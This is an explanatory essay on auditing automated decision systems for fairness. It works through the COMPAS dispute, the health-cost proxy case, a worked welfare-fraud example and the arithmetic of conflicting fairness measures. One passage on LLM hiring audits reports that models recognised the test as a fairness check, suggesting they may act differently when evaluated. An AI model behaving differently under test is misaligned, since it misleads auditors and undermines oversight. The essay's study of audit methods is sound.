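# Auditing AI for fairness when definitions of fairness and justice conflict

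## What an ethics-based audit is and why fairness is hard to audit

An ethics-based audit is a structured check of whether an automated system, or the organisation behind it, acts consistently with stated ethical principles. Banks, employers and public agencies use these systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a visit from a benefits inspector. Almost any set of principles an auditor might apply to them includes fairness. Fairness is hard to audit because it has several precise meanings, and a system can satisfy one while violating another.

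Suppose a city wants a yes-or-no answer from an auditor on whether its welfare-fraud model is fair. The model flags benefit claims for investigation, and the auditor compares the results for two groups of residents. Among the people flagged, investigators found fraud equally often in both groups, so a flag is equally strong evidence of fraud in either group. Among people with honest claims, however, the model flagged a much larger share of one group than of the other. Both comparisons are reasonable checks, but the model passes only the first.

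A similar public dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that helps US officials decide on bail, sentences and parole. The news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so the tool was fair by that measure. Computer scientists then proved that a tool can pass both tests only in highly unusual circumstances. An auditor can therefore have complete data, make no mistakes and still be unable to say whether such a tool is fair, because nobody has settled what fairness requires of it.

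### Who audits what, and against which principles

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether the present or past behaviour of a person, department or piece of technology is consistent with relevant principles or norms. By "automated decision-making system" they mean the model together with its code, data and setting of use, so an auditor who reads only the code has audited only part of the system. They write "ethics-based" rather than "ethical" because the term describes the standard the audit applies and doesn't imply that the auditor is ethical.

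An ethics-based audit judges an AI system against principles set outside the audit. An organisation may adopt public guidelines, such as those of the OECD, or write its own, provided the principles are coherent and justifiable. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), a review of the field, contrasts this approach with a definition that starts from an algorithm's negative effects on people's rights and interests. That definition probably only postpones the problem of defining fairness, since the auditor must still say which differences between groups count as a harm.

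Mökander and colleagues argue that audits are needed because automation changes when someone interprets a norm. A caseworker could work out what fair treatment meant for each claim. With a model, the developers build in one interpretation, often without noticing, and it then applies to every claim.

In their account, four parties have a role. The organisation that builds or uses the system is accountable for how the system behaves, and its managers are primarily responsible for making it ethically sound. An independent auditor verifies the organisation's claims and ensures there is enough documentation to answer questions from authorities or the people affected. An employee can count as independent, as long as the audit runs outside the normal chain of command. Regulators monitor the organisation on behalf of the government and the people affected.

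None of these parties is explicitly responsible for deciding what fairness means. In the city's case, the managers make that choice by default, and the claimants have no role of their own, although Mökander and colleagues want auditors to seek the views of diverse stakeholders. The audit also doesn't specify how anyone should act on its findings. Diakopoulos (2026) likewise argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits in general produce information, which other people must understand and use before anyone is held to account.

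A functionality audit examines the rationale for a system's decisions, a code audit examines its source code, and an impact audit examines the effects of its outputs, including how severe and how common they are. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine all three, and a well-known case shows why. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, and because less money had been spent on Black patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A code audit could easily have missed this, since the model predicted cost well. An impact audit would have revealed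 the disparity, but auditors would have needed a functionality audit to examine why cost was chosen as the target.

The city's two tests also disagree in an impact audit, and the counts cannot resolve the disagreement. To resolve it, someone has to go back to the rationale and ask what the city is trying to do and what it owes the people it investigates.

Mökander and colleagues call the ethics-based audit a "post-compliance" mechanism because it concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. A lawful system can still deserve criticism. They also distinguish auditing from certification, in which a third party issues an official document attesting to a status. An organisation can audit itself for internal purposes without publishing a certificate.

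Certification has since become more formal. In July 2025 the international standards body ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets requirements for firms that audit and certify "AI management systems", meaning an organisation's arrangements for handling AI responsibly. The city could earn such a certificate whatever the results of its two fairness tests, because the certificate covers how the city manages AI, not how one model treats two groups. An audit cannot supply the certificate of fairness the city asked for. The auditor can report only whether the model meets a stated definition of fairness.

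### Scores, flags and errors

Many of these systems give each person a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely their claim is to be fraudulent. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every claim that scores at or above it. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* warns against treating prediction and decision as one step, because a prediction does not determine the decision. For example, a city that hires more investigators can lower the threshold without changing the model.

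When the truth about a claim is known, the claim belongs in one of four boxes.

| | The claim is fraudulent | The claim is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **The system flags it** | True positive | False positive |
| **The system does not flag it** | False negative | True negative |

"Positive" means only that the system raised a flag. For the person concerned it is bad news.

Raising the threshold means fewer honest people are investigated but more fraud goes undetected, and lowering it does the opposite. No setting is neutral, because a false positive puts an honest claimant under suspicion, a false negative loses public money, and the model provides no basis for deciding which is worse.

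Filling in the table also requires a way to find out the truth. Whether a claimant is hiding income today has a right answer, but a city that investigates only flagged claims will never learn how many false negatives it has. What counts as a correct prediction of a future event is less clear. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a tool can be accurate when seven in ten of the people it scores as likely to reoffend do so, even if a particular person among them does not.

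To test for fairness, the auditor fills in the table separately for each group of people who share some characteristic, such as women or residents born abroad. The groups may differ in their base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property the system predicts (here, the share whose claims are fraudulent). The city's two tests conflict because the base rates differ. However, if inspectors have spent years looking harder at one group, they will have found more fraud in it, and this extra scrutiny may explain part of the recorded difference.

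### Fairness and justice

People often use "fairness" and "justice" interchangeably, and scholars who separate them do not all draw the line in the same place. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) apply fairness to the prediction and justice to the rule that uses predictions to distribute benefits or burdens. Their example is a bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay. The rule may be just, because it distributes loans according to what applicants deserve. But if the model systematically underestimates women's chances of repaying, the bank treats women unfairly even though its rule is just.

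Kuppler and colleagues conclude that fairness and justice never conflict and that an institution can have both, but this seems too simple. The city's two tests both concern errors in flagging, which Kuppler and colleagues treat as a matter of fairness, yet the tests give conflicting results. To choose between them, the city has to decide what it owes honest claimants, which is already a question of justice.

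Another usage, which suits auditing better, defines fairness by how a system treats one person or group compared with another. Justice then concerns what people are due, including how a society ought to distribute benefits and burdens. Anyone with the data can check the comparison a fairness measure makes, and an idea of justice explains why that comparison matters more than the others. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness, justice and equality as "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people may share an abstract understanding of them and still disagree about how they relate and what would achieve them in practice.

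### A constraint that more resources will not remove

Mökander and colleagues sort the obstacles to auditing by source, which matters because the remedies differ. Technical constraints include models too opaque to interpret and laboratory tests that poorly predict real behaviour. Future research will probably ease or change these constraints. Economic and social constraints come from incentives. Audits cost money, which burdens small firms most, and an organisation may cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that manipulated its cars' exhaust during emissions tests. Institutional constraints come from gaps in authority and access. For example, an auditor without data on group membership cannot look for disparities between groups, but a regulator with the right powers could fix that.

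Conceptual constraints come from disagreement about what a principle means. More than 75 organisations have published ethical guidelines for automated systems, which broadly agree on five principles, including justice. Much of this agreement is only in wording, and according to Mökander and colleagues, the guidelines often hide unresolved disputes about fairness and justice. The literature they reviewed contains more than six definitions of fairness, some of them mutually exclusive, and a system that follows one definition can increase discrimination as measured by another.

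If the city's auditor had an unlimited budget, full access and a completely honest client, the technical, economic and institutional obstacles would mostly shrink, but the two tests would disagree as much as before. This supports the claim that technical innovation and political decisions cannot easily overcome a conceptual constraint, and that organisations must manage it continuously, balancing ethical alignment against tolerance and respect for pluralism.

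A city council can vote on which test its fraud model must pass, and Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) say in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* that disagreements of this sort often require political solutions. When a libertarian ties fairness to free choice and a social democrat ties it to the distribution of outcomes, they disagree about what justice demands, and clearer terminology will not reconcile them. Politics can offer an institution whose decisions both accept as legitimate even when they dislike the result. A vote settles what the city will do with this model, but the losing side still believes the model is unfair, and a later council may reopen the question. Managing a conceptual constraint roughly means reaching such a decision without resolving the disagreement behind it.

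Mökander and colleagues conclude that, for auditing, it matters most that an organisation communicates its chosen definition of fairness transparently and justifies it publicly, more than which definition it chooses. This is persuasive as an account of the auditor's job, because an auditor has no special authority to decide between theories of justice. But it is easy to misread as a claim about fairness itself, which would be much weaker, since an honest claimant under investigation has every reason to care which test the city used.

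An organisation can easily abuse this approach, too, by calculating every measure, keeping the one it passes and writing a justification afterwards. This resembles what Mökander and colleagues call "ethics shopping", picking principles to justify what one already does. Publishing the choice makes such abuse riskier, since outsiders can ask about the measures left out, but does not prevent it. The approach therefore depends mostly on how well the choice is justified. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) likewise argues that even a very thorough assessment leaves open which fairness metrics deserve the most attention, and that whoever picks them has to defend the choice.

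Mökander and colleagues say the resolution should be, even if imperfect, "at least publicly defensible". The phrase comes from Whittlestone and colleagues, whose report for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research funder, covered conflicts between values in general. They were wary of settling such conflicts by cost-benefit analysis, which they thought technocratic. They recommended public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with the help of experts and moderators. They wanted deliberation to give all stakeholders a voice, identify trade-offs compatible with the rights and entitlements of those affected, and produce publicly defensible resolutions.

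The meaning of the phrase changed somewhat when it was applied to auditing. In 2019 it described the outcome of citizens deliberating, but by 2021 it described one function of an audit, which a small team can carry out without convening citizens. Mökander and colleagues kept the goal of giving stakeholders a voice, but the passage that borrows the phrase omits the goal concerning rights and entitlements. Without that goal, a well-argued public statement could pass as defensible even if it overrode something the claimants were entitled to, so the conditions for public defensibility need to be spelled out.

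### How auditors work now

Recent practice is uneven in both communication and justification. One of the fuller published examples is *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency by the head of an organisation that sells such audits. It follows about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022 through seven stages, from the employer's request to the handover of a shortlist. The audit compares the ratio between two groups' selection rates with a benchmark of 0.80, taken from US employment guidelines of 1978. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that EU and Spanish law contain no such number.

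Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. In shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, however, the ratio for women was 0.786, just under the benchmark. An auditor who checked only the overall result would have missed this. The vendor of the search platform did not disclose how it matches candidates to vacancies, which is a common institutional constraint. The records also held no data on candidates' skills or work experience, so nobody could check whether equally capable people fared equally. The audit therefore could not apply some definitions of fairness, whatever the arguments for them.

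Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study which found that only 5 percent of covered employers had posted a report, and that 96 percent of the published audits reported passing ratios. That pass rate is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because employers with bad results have a motive not to publish them. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system, and notes that an audit can comply with the New York law without fully assessing bias.

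In the European Union, a standards committee is now considering how to define fairness. A draft standard on testing for bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, expects the standard to help determine what counts as fair under the EU's AI Act, and argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over that decision. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, do not apply until 2 December 2027.

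## Setting up the test and calculating the fairness measures

Before comparing how the city's fraud model treats two groups, an auditor needs to know which decision is under examination, what outcome the model predicts, which groups matter and how the truth about each claim is established. The city will usually have made most of these choices before the auditor arrives. If one of them is bad, the auditor may find no problem with a system that treats people badly.

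### The decision and the target

The audited decision should be something that happens to a person. One score can feed several such decisions. In the US health-care case, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were enrolled in the extra-care programme automatically, while for those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the system only prompted a doctor to consider enrolling them. An audit of automatic enrolment would therefore not test whether the doctors' decisions were fair.

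In the city's case, the decision is to open an investigation, which doesn't stop anyone's payments but is still a burden. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, notes that investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

A model's target is the outcome it predicts, and a label is the recorded value of that outcome for one person. Developers often want to predict something they cannot measure, so they choose a stand-in they can measure. The health-care algorithm used cost as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Unusually for outside researchers, they obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with patients' later costs and health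 records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The researchers then checked the same scores against two outcomes, and the algorithm looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scores. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Both results were correct because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

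An auditor who accepted cost as the ground truth would have passed this algorithm, and more data or better statistics would only have made the auditor more confident. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want audits to record who chose the target variable, which alternatives they considered, and why it can stand in for the real goal.

Obermeyer and colleagues also measured how much the choice of target mattered. They trained new algorithms in the same way on different targets and looked at the patients each one ranked in the top 3 percent. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of this group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost algorithm's top group.

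The better-known rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no hospital knows in advance, so the 26.7 percent is probably a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice.

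The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most from it. Illness is itself a stand-in for that benefit, because hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

Sometimes no target is plainly wrong, and choosing one is a policy decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that the US tax authority, the IRS, which does not record race, audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arises among people who claim a tax credit for low-income workers. The main programme for checking these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, and in simulations, this target led to more audits of Black claimants. When the researchers changed the target to total underreported tax, Black claimants faced fewer audits than others. The largest underreporters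 were mostly people hiding business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The new target would detect more unpaid tax but make each audit more expensive. A government could defend either target, so an auditor can't treat the choice as a technical detail.

### The groups

The result can also depend on how the auditor groups people. In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) cite 1973 admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. In most of the departments they show, however, women had the higher acceptance rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Which comparison matters depends on whether the choice of department is an innocent explanation for the gap or part of the problem.

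Group averages can also hide unequal treatment of people who belong to two groups at once. A model might flag men and women equally often, and residents born abroad as often as those born locally, yet flag women born abroad far more often than anyone else. Auditors can check every combination of characteristics, but five characteristics with two values each already give 32 subgroups, and many will be too small to support any conclusion.

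The auditor must also find out which group each person belongs to. The hospital had patients' self-reported race. Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods, which is one reason they report a range rather than a single figure. A city could ask claimants directly, but Buyl and De Bie point out that people who have experienced discrimination may have good reason not to answer.

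### Where the "true" labels come from

Auditors usually treat the findings of past investigations as the truth about each claim. Extra scrutiny of one group can inflate its recorded base rate, and the findings may be wrong. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports.

The files may also be unrepresentative of all claimants. In Amsterdam's training data, more than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers in the ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. Investigators mostly open files on people they already suspect, so even if the labels are correct, the share of bad claims in the files is a poor estimate of the share among all claimants. If investigators needed less suspicion to open a file on one group than on another, the comparison between the groups' base rates is unreliable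 too.

In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training a model. Changing one label in five was enough to shift the fairness results noticeably, and wrong labels had a considerably larger effect than having too few people from the group in the data.

### One model, five measures

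Suppose, then, that the city has chosen a sensible target and somehow knows the truth about every claim. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 claimants. In group A 500 claims truly warrant investigation and in group B 200 do, so the base rates are 50 and 20 percent. These rates are far higher than a real city would expect, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The model produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
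|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and warrants investigation (true positive, TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but does not warrant it (false positive, FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, but warrants investigation (false negative, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, and does not warrant it (true negative, TN) | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The auditor can use these counts to calculate five measures for each group. The model is fair by a given measure if both groups have the same result.

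| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (statistical parity) | (TP + FP) / total | 50% | 20% | No |
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% | No |
| False positive share | FP / total | 10% | 4% | No |

The same model is fair by two measures and unfair by three. It also fails equalised odds, a combined standard that requires equal detection rates and equal false positive rates. As long as the base rates differ, no model that flags anyone could equalise all five measures.

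Most of the disagreement between the fairness measures comes from their denominators. The model wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. These errors make up 20 percent of everyone it flagged in each group (the false discovery rate, or one minus precision). They make up 20 percent of the 500 people it should have left alone in A, but only 5 percent of the 800 in B. As a share of the whole group, they are 10 percent in A and 4 percent in B.

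Each denominator fits a different concern. An investigator working through flagged claims will care about precision, because the lower it is, the more visits will be pointless. An honest claimant will care about the false positive rate, which is one in five in group A and one in twenty in group B. The false positive share measures how much wrongful investigation a group faces as a whole. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but the two can change differently because the share also depends on how many honest people the group contains.

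How the auditor states a gap also affects how large it looks. The false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points, or by a factor of four. The false positive shares differ by 6 points, or by a factor of two and a half. An organisation that wants to look good will quote the 6 points and a critic will quote the factor of four, so an auditor should publish the counts so that readers can calculate the gaps themselves.

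If the 2,000 claimants are only a sample of the city's caseload, chance also affects the results. The precision figure for group B is based on 200 flagged people, so it could be off by five or six points in either direction. The auditor could then say only that precision in the two groups is equal to within about seven points. The gap in false positive rates, however, is too large to be due to chance.

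### What wrong or missing labels do to the results

The example also shows how label bias can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose investigators were harsher on group A and recorded 50 of its 100 wrongly flagged claims as justified. The model and the claimants have not changed, but the auditor now sees 450 true positives and 50 false positives in group A. Its false positive rate falls from 20 to about 11 percent. Its false positive share falls from 10 to 5 percent, which is close to group B's 4 percent. Precision rises to 90 percent, so by that measure the model now seems to favour group A. The recorded base rate rises from 50 to 55 percent, which seems to justify flagging the group more often.

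Missing labels cause a different difficulty, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In the example, a city that investigated only flagged claims would know the true positives, the false positives and the size of each group, but could not tell false negatives from true negatives. It could still calculate the flag rate, precision and the false positive share, but not the detection rate or the false positive rate. An organisation may therefore use a measure because it has the data to calculate it, which is a weak reason to think the measure is the right one.

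Lenders also lack some outcomes, because they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common approach, which treats the people with known outcomes as if they were the whole population. This is convenient, but it ignores the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses another approach, which uses a second model to predict them. The fairness result then depends partly on that model's predictions, which may be less accurate for one group.

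The most reliable solution is to check some people at random. Elzayn and colleagues could study the effects of different targets because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 randomly chosen taxpayers. If the city investigated 100 unflagged claimants at random in each group, it would expect to find about 20 claims that warranted investigation in A and 5 in B. Scaling these up to all 500 unflagged people in A and 800 in B gives the missing counts of 100 and 40. However, the city has to investigate people it has no reason to suspect, and some of them will reasonably object.

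### Measures that need more than counts

Calibration concerns scores and not flags. A model is calibrated across groups if, at every score, the same proportion of people in each group turns out to warrant investigation:

P(warrants investigation | score s, group A) = P(warrants investigation | score s, group B), for every s.

Equal precision is a weaker condition than calibration because it averages over everyone who is flagged. Suppose that half of the flagged people in each group score 0.9 and half score 0.7. In group A, 90 percent of the first half and 70 percent of the second warrant investigation, for a total of 400 people. In group B the figure might be 80 percent in both halves, for a total of 160. The counts and the precision would be the same as before, but a score of 0.9 would mean something different in each group. To check calibration, the auditor needs everyone's score and reliable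 outcomes across the whole range, including for people the model did not flag. Calibration is also always relative to a target. The health-care algorithm, for example, was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

Individual fairness drops the comparison of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that people who are similar for the purpose of a given task should receive similar decisions. In mathematical terms,

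D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is how different two people are in the respects that matter, M(x) and M(y) are the model's treatment of them, and D is the difference between those treatments. Two nearly identical claimants should face nearly identical chances of a flag. This captures something that group averages miss, since a model could flag 20 percent of each group and still choose those people arbitrarily.

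The hard part is defining d, because someone has to decide whether a claimant with irregular wages is relevantly similar to one with a steady salary, and counting outcomes cannot settle that. Buyl and De Bie argue that an unbiased test of similarity would be as hard to develop as a fair model, because anyone who had the test could use it to build the model. This is a strong objection to individual fairness as a complete definition, but a weaker one to a modest version in which the auditor looks for pairs of claimants whom nearly everyone would consider alike and checks whether the model treated them differently.

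Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017, compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. The model is fair to a claimant in group A if her chance of a flag would have been the same had she belonged to group B:

P(flag if she were in A | her circumstances) = P(flag if she were in B | her circumstances).

If she had been born in another country, she might also have had a different job, address and work history. The comparison has to include those changes as well as the new country of birth, so the auditor needs a causal model, an account of what influences what. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that data alone generally cannot identify the right causal model, because different ones can fit the same data equally well. Experiments and expert knowledge help to narrow the choice, but two competent auditors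 could still disagree about the causes and reach opposite verdicts on the same AI model.

An easier test is to change only the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because ethnicity is complex and few aspects of it are as easy to change as a name.

### Why these measures fit language models poorly

The city's model makes one kind of decision about one population, and its predictions can be checked against an outcome. A general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, has no single decision, population or outcome. The same model may rank job applicants and draft emails. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) reviewed the main definitions of fairness and concluded that each either doesn't extend to such models or is infeasible in practice.

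Group measures count errors over a population, and nobody can say what that population is for a model with millions of uses. Individual fairness would need a test of similarity for every task, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for each. Removing sensitive information doesn't work either, because ordinary text is full of clues about the people who wrote it. Removal also isn't always desirable, since a doctor often needs to know a patient's sex, even if a lender perhaps should not know an applicant's.

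The title is stronger than the argument, since Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no mathematical proof and that new definitions might avoid the problems they describe. Their practical advice, to evaluate a language model in a specific use, is easier to accept. Several of the measures become usable again once an employer has fixed the task, the applicants and the instructions.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models this way, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and attached 40 names chosen to suggest different races and genders. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after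 the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring task, where the models shortlisted 56 percent of applications, the gap between Black and white names was about 0.2 percentage points.

Some other results make it harder to read this as a clear pass. Candidates at the top of a list gained about 0.11 places in the ranking, which is at least comparable to any racial difference the researchers measured. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias, so the obvious way to run the audit may reveal little about their ordinary behaviour. To avoid this problem, the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Even then, hiring was the only setting where they could rule out a ranking penalty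 as large as the one an earlier study had reported.

The audit also had no true labels. The applicants were invented and never start the job, so nobody can say which of them the models should have shortlisted. Without that information, auditors can't calculate precision, detection rates or false positive rates. They can only compare selection rates and run a narrow version of the counterfactual test.

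Other audits have found different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 matched pairs of applications. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most later models also favoured women over men.

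But Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries and found that the male version of a résumé received the higher average estimate in every test, by 1 to 3 percent. The male and female versions also differed in a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which explain part of the gap. An employer might conclude that a model favours women if it audited only interview invitations, or that the model favours men if it audited only salary estimates. An auditor of a language model should therefore report the model version, the instructions and the output tested, and an employer who changes any of them needs a new test.

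## Proving which measures conflict and reducing the conflict

Fairness measures conflict because simple arithmetic links them. An auditor can use that arithmetic to work out which combinations are impossible before anyone trains another model. Much of the research on these conflicts began as an attempt to explain the dispute over COMPAS.

### Why both sides of the COMPAS dispute were right

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica took the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested each person again within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend.

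| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (one minus the detection rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's charge of racial bias rests on the first two rows. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, thought these were the wrong measures. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge and relies on the bottom row, where the two groups are close. The sides barely disagreed about the facts. ProPublica's own analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), had already reported the 63 and 59 percent, and added that the tool made very different kinds of mistakes about the two groups.

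Both results have held up fairly well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates was still large at a cut-off of 7, rather than ProPublica's 4, which some critics thought was too low. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. For the company's result, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports statistical tests that support the narrower claim that precision is no lower for Black defendants than for white defendants.

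*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake in the data that raised the recorded reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affected precision but hardly changed the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on how many people reoffended. All these figures also count a new arrest as reoffending and miss people who reoffended but were never caught.

### The identity that links the measures

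Chouldechova showed that the base rate, precision, detection rate and false positive rate of any group must satisfy one equation. If p is the base rate, then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate.

The derivation starts by multiplying p by the detection rate, which gives the true positives as a share of the group. For each true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. At 80 percent precision, this ratio is 0.25, or one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying the true positive share by this ratio gives the false positives as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the honest share of the group, gives the false positive rate.

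In the city's example, precision and detection are both 80 percent in each group. Half the claims in group A warrant investigation, so the equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent. In group B, a fifth of the claims do, so the rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 percent. Only the first term differs, and it is four times as large for A. As long as precision and detection are equal across the groups and the model makes any false positives, the false positive rate in A must therefore be four times the rate in B.

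In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. By the same calculation, if COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had detected the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS detected a larger share of Black reoffenders. The difference in base rates therefore made some conflict unavoidable, but it did not alone determine the size of the gap that ProPublica found.

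The auditor can now show the city what each kind of equality would cost.

| What the city makes equal | Precision (A / B) | Detection rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Honest people flagged (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection, as now | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 100 / 40 |
| Detection, and false positive rates at 5% | 94% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 5% / 5% | 25 / 40 |
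| Detection, and false positive rates at 20% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 100 / 160 |
| Precision, and false positive rates at 5% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% | 25 / 40 |
| Flag rates at 35%, with the fewest possible errors | 100% / 57% | 70% / 100% | 0% / 19% | 0 / 150 |

To equalize false positive rates at 5 percent, the city would need a much better model for group A, one that wrongly flags 25 people instead of 100 and still finds the same 400 bad claims. Equalizing them at 20 percent is much easier, because the city only has to flag another 120 honest people in group B. But precision there would fall to 50 percent, and nobody in group A would be better off. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a review by one of the researchers who proved the impossibility results, notes that satisfying even compatible measures can mean making worse predictions for one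 group without improving anything for the other.

If the city instead insists on equal precision and equal false positive rates, it must miss most of the fraud in group A, finding 100 bad claims there instead of 400. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in Broward County. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while holding precision at 59 percent, would have meant missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ and equalise the false positive and false negative rates.

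### Equal flag rates and similar people

Statistical parity is harder to combine with accuracy, because even perfect predictions would not let the city achieve both. The city now flags 700 people, or 35 percent of all claimants. If it flagged 35 percent of each group, it would flag 350 people in group B, where only 200 claims warrant investigation, so at least 150 of those flags would be wrong. In group A, it could flag at most 350 of the 500 people whose claims warrant investigation.

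Statistical parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group's flag rate is p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is the share of the group that is dishonest. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same detection rate and false positive rate. If p differs between the groups, their flag rates can then match only if the detection rate equals the false positive rate. In that case, an honest person would be as likely to face investigation as a dishonest one, so the model would be no better than selecting people at random.

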